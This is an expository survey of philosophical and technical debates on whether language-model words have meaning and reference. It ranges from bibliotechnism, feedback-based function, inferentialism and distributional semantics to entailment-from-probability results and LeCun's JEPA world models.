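Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. They call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word on the page has basic meaning, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. Printed copies of the biography have derivative meaning because a causal chain connects them to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise this chain, so if a loose page flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still refer to the poet.

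Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences. To explain how new sentences can have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from human text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but even if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the whole sentence meaningless, because only chance put the words in that order. The second program takes a human sentence and replaces every name in it with a random name. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but Lederman and Mahowald hold that it has a meaning, because its words get their meaning from the texts they came from and the program reliably keeps the original sentence's grammatical structure.

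They generalise this into a rough test, which they don't claim is necessary or sufficient. Take a high-level property P, such as being grammatical. If the program would reliably produce output with P when given human text with P, and output without P when given text without P, then it is causally sensitive to P and can pass P on to sentences nobody has written.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that a copier preserves meaning only because it preserves the text. The name-swapping program changes the text, so if its new sentences have meaning, a program can pass meaning on without copying. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still trace that meaning to the people who set up the program, as one might with the station's departure board.

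Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty for their own account. Models can invent a name for something new and keep using it, and such a name has no earlier reference to inherit. They think this behaviour is easier to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has these states if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should treat novel names as some evidence that models have them. The strength of that evidence depends on how plausible one finds interpretationism, which is a disputed theory of mind.

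Agents constantly name things and use the names later, and often the software they work in fixes what a name refers to. Suppose an agent creates a folder, names it "harbour-notes" and later reports that harbour-notes contains three files. The command that created the folder also attached the name to it, and the file system maintains that link whatever anyone believes. Attaching the name in this way is close to what Kripke called an initial baptism. This explanation doesn't cover a name for something that exists only in the conversation, such as an imaginary animal.

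### Function and feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière are after more than borrowed meaning. They want to know whether states inside a model are about the world, and they take their standard from the theories of representation mentioned earlier. Put step by step, such a theory requires:

1. **Information.** A state correlates with something in the world because a causal chain connects the two.
2. **Use.** The system uses the state because of the information it carries.
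3. **Function.** The state is there because carrying the information helped in the past, through evolution or learning. It now has something it is supposed to do.
4. **Error.** A state with a function can fail in it, and so misrepresent the world.

Proponents of this view think text can provide information about the world, because what people write is shaped by the things they have dealt with. The chain from those things to a model is long, but people also learn about many things through long chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but what they say about it is still about uranium because they learned of it from others. On this view, a model is a further link in such a chain.

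Function is harder to establish. Training on next-token prediction gives a model the function of predicting tokens, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and argue that training on human feedback gives it an ultimate function that prediction serves. The raters' criteria usually include truthfulness, so a false answer to a factual question should be rated lower because of how the world is. Training therefore preserves the internal states that help produce true answers, and when the model later gives a false answer, it fails at something it is supposed to do. The model can represent the world without being right very often, just as prey animals that frequently mistake harmless noises for predators still represent predators.

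They also suggest, tentatively, that examples in a prompt may give a model a temporary function, such as supplying the numerical code for a colour word after seeing a few others with their codes. They suggest too that training a model only to predict the moves of a board game may select for states that carry information about the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on images does not by itself give a model's words meaning. CLIP, an early model of images and text, learned from captioned pictures by making the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. This connects words with pictures, but they see nothing in it that could give CLIP the function of representing the world correctly. They also imagine an implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the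 recordings. The network's words would have very rich links to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still only be continuing recordings, much as a language model continues text.

A robot body doesn't guarantee that a model's words refer to things either. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carries out, but the developers did not train the model on whether the apple arrived. By contrast, Hill and colleagues rewarded an agent in a virtual room for picking up the right object after it had learned the object's name, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this agent's words refer. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, then, reference depends on training, and the words of a model that takes in images can refer if its training also rewards accuracy.

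The contrast with CLIP may be too sharp. CLIP's matching task is also sensitive to the world, because whether a caption belongs with a photograph usually depends on what was in front of the camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that CLIP's training rewards whatever pairing is in the data, even if the caption is wrong. But feedback training has the same problem, since raters can prefer a wrong answer.

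The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, reaches the same main conclusion as the preprint. The preprint suggested that learning might be enough without selection, but in their summary of the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning and training as forms of selection. They also discuss newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception, action and success. Some internal states of these models persist because they help the models choose actions that work. They add that a model's states might have content that doesn't match any human concept.

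### Whether feedback is about the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts for the sake of argument that content depends on a history of selection, but denies that this history connects a model's internal states to the world. It argues that these states represent which words occur together before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that nothing in principle guarantees a link to the facts, because people can alter the training text and the ratings as they like.

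If most raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney", and the states that help produce this answer will persist because they match the raters' opinion. This differs from the case of prey animals, whose false alarms persisted through evolution because predators ate the animals that failed to notice a real predator. The actual capital affects training only through what raters think it is, and even less directly if a reward model imitates the raters.

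But facts can influence raters' opinions. A rater who looks up Australia's capital marks down "Sydney" because the capital is Canberra, so that fact helps explain the model's internal states. The argument from feedback is therefore fairly good for matters that raters check, but poor where they go by what sounds plausible, such as when they know about a save only from a transcript. Developers can avoid this problem by training on outcomes that a program checks.

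A general reward for truth is also not enough on its own for a function-based theory of meaning. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out, such a theory needs functions directed at particular things, and representations that help to fulfil them. Training that favours true answers doesn't show that any state in the model has the function of carrying information about a particular thing, such as uranium. To show that, researchers would have to find the state and demonstrate that the answers depend on it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), however, treats patterns of activation inside the network as the representations, and argues that how developers train language models satisfies the selection requirement.

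The standard may also seem too easy to meet. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objected that engineers select the internal states of any simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. The theory can allow that such states have content, because content in this sense doesn't require understanding.

### Meaning in human practice

Other philosophers focus more on how people use words than on where the words came from. They often draw on Robert Brandom, who holds that meaning comes from giving and asking for reasons. A person who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others keep track of what that person is committed to and entitled to say.

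Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes that in a conversation with a language model, only the person receiving an output enforces standards of correctness and only people are accountable for it. Whether the output counts as a reason or as evidence depends on what people do with it. Fenoglio accepts that some models can report on their own internal states, though only in a limited and unreliable way, but denies that these reports are therefore commitments. To make a commitment, a system would need a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it. No behaviour could prove that a system has such a position, which Fenoglio says is a deliberate feature of the account. Greater capability would therefore not give a model this position, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could.

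The account fits a chatbot better than an agent. When an agent sends a command with the wrong file name, the operating system rejects it. Fenoglio could still say that the standard comes from people, since they decided what the operating system should reject, but the command fails even if no person ever sees it or responds to it.

Leighton starts from much the same view of language and counts models as participants. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, people rely on the answer, infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon, and the model can revise its answer when someone corrects it. Maps have no intentions either, but we still judge them correct or incorrect. Leighton holds that models are sensitive to norms, meaning that they adjust and repair what they say to keep the exchange working, but not responsible for them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments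 they can be held to. Leighton would add intentions, causal links or functions to this account only where a particular purpose requires them.

Fenoglio and Leighton agree that a model can't be held responsible for what it says, but disagree about whether it can take part in the practice without that responsibility. Leighton uses the example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie to argue that communication doesn't need elaborate intentions. The example also challenges Fenoglio's view, since nobody holds a two-year-old responsible in the way they would an adult. Fenoglio could answer that adults are already drawing the child into the practice.

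An advantage of Leighton's claim is that experiments can provide evidence for or against it. If a model gives up a right answer as readily as a wrong one whenever a user objects, it is responding to the objection and not to any norm of correctness.

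## The view that meaning lies in relations between words

Brandom's account of claims and reasons is one of several theories on which a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words or concepts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) groups these theories under conceptual semantics and contrasts them with theories that start from reference. They suit language models better than most theories do, because text contains a great many relations between words. Researchers disagree about whether those relations are enough. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

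### Conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning consists largely in its relations to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps larger than a house, though these share no visible feature. Very roughly, a stamp is whatever you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone delivers it. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already tied to "payment".

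Most people can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but "force equals mass times acceleration" still means something to them. The equation relates its three terms to one another without defining any of them. Some phrases, such as "aphid-sized accordion", have meaning even though the things they describe don't exist.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. The octopus could not pick out a coconut, but people who had never heard of H₂O could not pick out water by its composition, and their word "water" already meant something. On this view, meaning comes in degrees. Reference is an optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others, and a model that gained cameras or the ability to act would have richer concepts.

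If this is right, researchers can tell what a model means only by studying how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill think training on text could produce the right relations because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

Their examples show that reference isn't enough for meaning and that some words have meaning without referring to anything. But a person's concept of a stamp is also connected to the acts of paying and posting, while a model that has only read about stamps has at most the verbal part of the concept's role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Similarity between words is a weaker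 relation than either. A program could place "bachelor" close to "unmarried" and still fail to infer that a bachelor has no wife.

### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that text reveals such relations goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that the contexts in which a word occurs characterise it. Suppose that a small collection of text contains three words near three others this many times:

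| | "drink" | "hot" | "missed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| "coffee" | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| "bus" | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of how similar two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. "Tea" and "coffee" both have length 10, and the products of their matching entries add up to 48 + 48 = 96, so their similarity is 96/100, or 0.96. For "tea" and "bus" it is 18/50, or 0.36. A program whose only information about drinks is these counts therefore places "tea" closer to "coffee" than to "bus".

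Counting neighbouring words has limits. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "soup", so their vectors are similar although the words are opposites. Neural networks learn their vectors through prediction and adjust them to the surrounding text, so they can capture more than shared neighbours.

Piantadosi and Hill cite several studies in which the arrangement of word vectors matched something people know. Grand and colleagues recovered scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous from the vectors. Lample and colleagues aligned the vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without using a list of corresponding words.

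### Matching words to things by their arrangement

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that this kind of similarity is relevant to reference too. In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), for example, he argues that spaces of word vectors have nearly the same shape as perceptual and physical spaces. If so, a learner might connect words with things by matching the shapes.

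Colour is the standard example. People see orange as lying between red and yellow, and an arrangement of colour words learned from text might preserve that order. Piantadosi and Hill report that Abdou and colleagues recovered important parts of the geometry of colour from a text-trained model. Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that tied words to actual values, and the models could then align their own structure with the real one. Researchers have looked for the same kind of match in experiments on maps and board games.

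In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended the idea to whole networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They tested this by measuring, on captioned pictures, how often a language model and a vision model agreed on which items were nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

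Later tests support a narrower claim. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors that one text model assigns to passages into those of another without using any matched pairs, which would be hard if the two spaces shared little structure. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the increase reflects no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though the items that different networks place close together still overlapped to some extent.

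### What assertions can teach

None of this settles what text can teach in principle. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) addressed that question with proofs about formal languages in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started with assertions in code, such as "assert x == 3", which lets a reader infer that x has the value 3 at that point, assuming that programmers mostly write assertions that hold. To find the most that could be learned from such evidence, they gave an ideal learner an oracle. The learner can choose any two expressions and a context, and the oracle answers whether the expressions have the same value there.

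In some languages, relations between expressions are enough to work out which ones have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple sums. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents an expression by the position of the first string equal to it. For "2+2" and "1+3", that string is "4", so both are represented by the position of "4". This position does not encode what four is, but the learner can use it to sort expressions correctly into those that are equal and those that are not.

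Learning meaning from relations between expressions can fail when an expression's value changes with its context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programs, each of which contains a number n and checks whether n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000 and the check has always been true. M could be infinite or 1,001, and these cases differ when n is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M fits the answers as well as an infinite M does, so no finite number of questions guarantees a correct representation in every context.

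This limit is real, but it doesn't obviously come from learning from text. Running the programs would give the learner the same information as the oracle, one value of n at a time, and would leave the same doubt. Access to M itself would help. The proof also requires that the learner never make a mistake, a standard no human speaker meets. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

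### Entailment in the statistics of text

A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) took a different approach and reached a more hopeful result. It asked whether text probabilities reveal entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Their idea is that text reflects people's aims in writing it, since people tend to write what they believe and avoid repeating what they have already made clear.

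The simplest version assumes speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx)

Their illustration of possible situations, in which John has between zero and three cats, can be made numerical. Suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has zero, one, two or three cats, and can write "John has at least one cat", write "John has at least two cats", or stop. Someone who believes John has two or three cats chooses each of the three options with probability 1/3. Someone who believes John has one cat can only write the first sentence or stop, each with probability 1/2. Someone who believes John has no cats can only stop.

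| First two sentences | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "At least two", then "at least one" | ¼ × ⅑ + ¼ × ⅑ | 0.056 |
| "At least two", twice | ¼ × ⅑ + ¼ × ⅑ | 0.056 |
| "At least one", then "at least two" | ¼ × ⅑ + ¼ × ⅑ | 0.056 |
| "At least one", twice | ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ⅑ + ¼ × ⅑ | 0.118 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The last two differ, so the reverse doesn't hold. The difference comes entirely from speakers who believe that John has exactly one cat.

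Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh the information a sentence gives the listener against the cost of producing it, and they assume that the listener has fully absorbed everything so far. Writing $ for the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

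Suppose that after writing "at least one", writers stop twenty times for every time they repeat it. If "at least two" entails "at least one", then after writing "at least two" they should also stop twenty times for every time they add "at least one", because in both cases the addition tells the reader nothing new. The paper that proposed this test of entailment later received an erratum, because two sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

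The result concerns an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to compare four-word sentences, and about ten million times as many to compare ten-word sentences. Merrill and colleagues recovered entailment, imperfectly, from simple models trained on an artificial language with three possible situations. They doubted that the neural models of the time could do the same for English, because the test for entailment depends on the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice, and ordinary training does little to make a model estimate that probability accurately.

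### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried it. They took sentence pairs that people had already labelled for entailment and used the probabilities of six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, to compute

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

In theory, a score near zero indicates entailment, and other pairs should usually score higher. In the tests, entailed pairs instead scored higher than the others, except in some special cases, such as sentences built around "and" and "or". The scores still separated the two groups well above chance on the general collections of sentence pairs, and better than a comparison based on sentence length. The separation was clearer for models that were better at predicting text.

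This is probably because people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles suggest. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of the sentences checked, whereas the researchers estimated that fully non-redundant speakers would produce at most about one in 100,000. Many repeated a point for emphasis. Others stated a conclusion, as when a reviewer complains at length about watery oysters and then calls them disappointing.

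The models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but the theory did not predict how. Merrill and colleagues chose the reversed direction after seeing the data, and they admit that errors in the models' estimates could also have caused the reversal. They sketch an explanation based on how a good argument makes its conclusion easier to take in, but it doesn't yet predict when the test will reverse.

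### What a sentence leaves to its context

Entailment is a relation between standing meanings. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, instead ask how well anyone could recover what a speaker intended from the words alone. They measure the remaining uncertainty with entropy, written H. For an intended meaning M, an utterance U and a context C,

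H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second is the uncertainty that context resolves. Suppose someone asks "Got any gum?" and the words alone are equally likely to mean "Do you have any gum?" or "Does she have any gum?" A listener who knows the context can tell which is meant, but a reader who has only the words can only guess, however much text they have read before. Cheng and Cotterell use this to derive an upper bound on how often any method could recover the meaning from the words.

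Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and about a fifth of these lines do. Cheng and Cotterell estimated that no method working from the line alone could name the right pronoun in more than about 93% of cases. A rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and guessed "I" if there wasn't got 85%. The six models they tried did little better, and all stayed below the bound. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text, but this gave them no clear advantage, presumably because the test didn't include images of the scenes.

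The bound concerns what the input contains, and it would also apply to a person reading the same isolated line. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually has, so their result supports Bender and Koller less than it first appears to. It does apply directly to agents, though. If a user writes "delete the old one", the agent may need a list of the user's files to work out which file they mean, and training cannot replace that list.

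### One structure, many domains

The main objection to the relational view is that different domains can share a structure. In the example about John's cats, we could replace the number of cats with the floor a lift has reached, from the ground floor to the third. "The lift has reached at least the second floor" entails "the lift has reached at least the first floor", and with the same assumptions about speakers, every number in the table stays the same. The test recovers the entailment in both cases, but the probabilities don't distinguish cats from floors.

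A larger body of text would distinguish them, since people write that cats purr and lifts get stuck. But the extra text only adds structure, and the larger structure may have other matches. Merrill and colleagues (2022) show that text probabilities can reveal any relation between meanings, provided that any two assignments of meaning that disagree about the relation give at least one text a different probability. Entailment may well meet this condition, but reference does not if Putnam's reshuffling of objects works, because the reshuffling changes what words refer to while leaving every text as probable as before.

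The same problem affects one of Piantadosi and Hill's examples. They argue that a symbol such as AND means "and" only because of how it interacts with TRUE and FALSE. An electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Swapping TRUE with FALSE and AND with OR throughout leaves the pattern of interactions unchanged, so the gate alone does not determine which of the two it computes. A larger system can break this particular symmetry, for example because people tend to assert what they think is true.

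The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's claim that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose three cities are ordered by the relation "is north of". We can give a spoon, a hat and a candle the same structure by defining a relation that holds between the spoon and the hat, the hat and the candle, and the spoon and the candle, and between no other pairs. Any collection with enough members can be given any structure in this way, so if we know only that some relation in the world has a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. Russell accepted the criticism.

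### What else could fix reference

One reply is to count only real relations that people respond to, such as distance between cities or similarity between colours, and to exclude relations that someone has made up by listing pairs. A large, irregular structure may then match very few domains. David Lewis defended such a restriction in answer to Putnam. It makes Søgaard's proposal more plausible, since the actual space of colours is uneven and can't be rotated onto itself like a perfect wheel. But researchers who compare a model's colour words with human colour perception have already chosen the domain. A good match shows that the model's vectors could serve as a map of colours, but doesn't by itself make them about colours. Patel and Pavlick's experiment does supply a connection, but it comes from the few examples rather than from the relations between words.

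Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is only one part of meaning, so a structure that leaves reference open may still provide much of the rest. This is a reasonable answer for "justice" or "prime number", but it helps less with the name of a file or a customer, because such a name is mainly used to identify a particular one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises a related objection, that saying words relate to the world as speakers conceive it, rather than to the world itself, weakens the demand for reference but doesn't explain how a model's meanings are grounded.

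Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that relations between words cannot replace reference but argues that a model could acquire reference through them. He objects to picturing reference as a hook from one word to one thing, because nobody can inspect the hooks in another person's mind. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how that person uses the name, tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepts corrections and carries on the conversation. These abilities rest on what Rhee calls a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and social uses. Text contains traces of these profiles, and training turns those traces into numerical relations inside the model. Rhee concludes that a model might have a derivative form of reference, without perception or understanding.

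This avoids Newman's objection, because Rhee does not rely on structure alone to fix reference. The connection comes from human practice, as it does for Mandelkern and Linzen. He adds an account of how a model could use the inherited connection, by activating the part of a profile that fits the context. As evidence, he cites features inside models that respond to particular entities, though he calls this evidence indirect. Such a feature would show that a model keeps track of a topic in conversation, but not what the topic refers to. On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" would have the same profile as on Earth but refer to a different liquid.

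Agents can face an everyday version of Twin Earth. Suppose a company keeps two servers with identical files and folders, and an agent reports that "the server" is out of space. Everything the agent has read about one server is equally true of the other. The cable or network address through which the harness ran the command connects the report to one of them.

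## The view that meaning requires learning from the world itself

A network address can tie an agent's report to one server rather than to an identical one, but an engineer had to set that address up. Supporters of the fourth view want a system to form such connections itself, by learning from what it perceives and does, and they think text is the wrong place to start. Harnad developed the view to explain how symbols get their meaning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has turned it into a research programme. He talks more about intelligence than meaning, so his arguments bear mainly on tracking.

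### Naming what one can recognise

In Harnad's 1990 proposal, a system first keeps copies of what reaches its senses, which let it judge how alike two things look. From these copies it learns which features separate one kind of thing from another, such as horses from cows. A name for a kind that the system can recognise is a grounded symbol, and grounded symbols can combine. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise the first zebra they see.

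A language model has read the same description of zebras, but on Harnad's view it has no grounded words with which to understand it. Harnad also requires the system itself to connect words to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1968 MIT program, which moved virtual blocks on command and answered questions about them. Its answers depended on the state of its virtual world. But "red" and "block" corresponded to features of that world only because Winograd had programmed them to, so by Harnad's standard their meaning came from him.

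### A child's eyes and a library of text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the data a language model reads with the data a child sees. In the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, gives these figures:

| | Language model | Four-year-old child |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text | 16,000 waking hours |
| Rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 1 byte per second |
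| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

The child's total is 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 million bytes per second, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish the model's text.

Two years earlier, LeCun (2024) had estimated that the child receives 50 times as much data as the model. His two figures have since become almost equal, mainly because he now assumes that each nerve fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. His figure for the text has also grown by a factor of 4.5. The estimates are too rough for the remaining difference to be meaningful, and in a June talk in Zurich, also called *World Models* (2026), LeCun described the two amounts as the same.

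It is still true that a child takes in as many bytes in four years as nearly all public text contains. But bytes measure volume, not how much there is to learn, and most of what reaches the eye hardly changes from one second to the next. LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs the parts to be related. That's true, but text is redundant too. Children born blind also receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. LeCun says touch probably supplies a similar amount, though his calculation covers only sight.

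Another difficulty is that the amount of visual data can't by itself explain the child's advantage. By his figures, a four-year-old has been awake for sixteen thousand hours, which is about how much video people upload to YouTube in 30 minutes, so engineers can easily supply more. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a video model on more than a million hours, over sixty times as many, and the model still falls far short of a four-year-old.

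The kind of data a learner gets might matter, not just the amount. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) notes that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day, mostly in interaction with other people. At 5,000 words a day, a four-year-old would have heard about 7 million words, while the model in LeCun's table has read nearly three million times as many. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about language models and linguistics, reports that several of them thought children get far fewer words than models do but much richer input.

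### Details nobody could predict

LeCun's second argument is that the method behind language models doesn't suit the physical world. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite. Possible video frames can't be listed in the same way, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

In Zurich, LeCun asked his audience to imagine a camera that turns across the lecture hall and stops halfway. A system could predict that the room has another wall, perhaps with windows, but it couldn't predict people's faces or which chairs were empty. Systems that he and his colleagues trained to predict pixels produced blurry pictures, because the best single guess was an average of everything that might happen. If a dot will be black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, a prediction g has an expected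 squared error of ½g² + ½(1 − g)², which is lowest at g = ½. The system therefore learns to predict grey, even though the dot is never grey.

The number of possibilities can't be the whole problem, since the number of possible pages of text is also astronomical and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Engineers have tried the same approach with video, cutting frames into small squares and treating the squares like words. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that this doesn't work very well because so many of the details aren't in the input. A system that has to guess them anyway learns little from doing so.

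Modern video generators produce sharp pictures, but LeCun points out that they only need to produce one plausible video, not represent all the possible ones. Others define world models differently than he does. A survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, counts the video-based simulators of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA as world models alongside V-JEPA 2, but notes a dispute about whether OpenAI's video generator Sora is one.

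### Foreseeing what an action will do

The third argument is about agents. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that almost no current agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. He distinguishes two kinds of agent. A reactive agent goes straight from the situation to an action, which is how he thinks agents based on language models work. A planning agent uses a world model to predict the result of each possible action, and it searches for actions whose predicted result fits the task.

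For most language-model agents, the argument that matters is about predicting the consequences of actions. An agent that works on files gets text back from its environment, so it doesn't need visual input or the ability to predict video. But if it deletes the wrong folder, it may not be able to undo the mistake, and predicting the result beforehand could have prevented it.

LeCun's description of these agents is too simple, though. A language model can write out a prediction of what a command will do before issuing it, and its network may contain an implicit world model learned by predicting text. LeCun concedes to Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He wants systems to search over abstract representations rather than strings of words.

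LeCun's own programme also has a gap. He says that nobody has yet shown how to make a machine learn to plan at several levels. To get from his office in New York to Paris, for example, he would plan to reach the airport and catch a plane, then plan how to reach the airport, then how to get down to the street. He couldn't plan the trip as a sequence of muscle movements, partly because he doesn't know in advance how long he will wait for a taxi.

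### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of the missing data instead of the data itself, so it can leave out unpredictable details. For a film of a tree in the wind, the representation might keep the swaying of the branches and drop the position of each leaf.

V-JEPA 2 learns from video in five steps:

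1. **Mask.** Software cuts a video clip y into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in size, and removes many of them. The remainder is x.
2. **Encode.** A network called the encoder, E, turns x into vectors.
3. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor P, receives these vectors and markers Δ that show where blocks are missing. It estimates the vectors for the missing blocks.
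4. **Make the target.** A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip y and produces the actual vectors for those blocks.
5. **Compare.** Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimated and the actual vectors.

Assran and colleagues write the loss as

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Ē is the slow copy, and the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. sg stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction that prevents training from adjusting Ē directly to make the target easier to hit.

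Without some such precaution, the system can cheat. If the encoder gives every video the same vector, the predictor only has to repeat that vector, and the loss falls to zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 uses the slow copy against it. After each training step, the copy's parameters θ̄ move a little towards the encoder's parameters θ:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

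When m is 0.999, for example, the copy moves a thousandth of the way. A constant output would still give a loss of zero, so this method makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out.

LeCun also presents a newer method, SIGReg, which adds a term to the loss. This term penalises the encoder unless the vectors for a batch of inputs, measured along many different directions, form the same bell curve in each. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would produce a spike instead and incur a heavy penalty. The aim is to make the vectors carry as much information as possible. LeCun admits that researchers have only upper bounds on this information, not an exact measure, and that raising an upper bound may not raise the information itself. He says the approach is to choose a good bound and "cross our fingers".

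### From prediction to planning

A model trained only on videos has not learned to predict the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. This predictor takes the current vectors and a proposed arm movement and estimates the vectors for the next frame. Feeding its estimates back in lets it predict the results of several movements in a row.

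To give such a system a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a target z_g, and a search looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_g ‖₁

where ẑₜ₊ₕ is the predicted representation after the last of those actions. The search program tries many random sequences, keeps the best, tries new ones close to them, and repeats.

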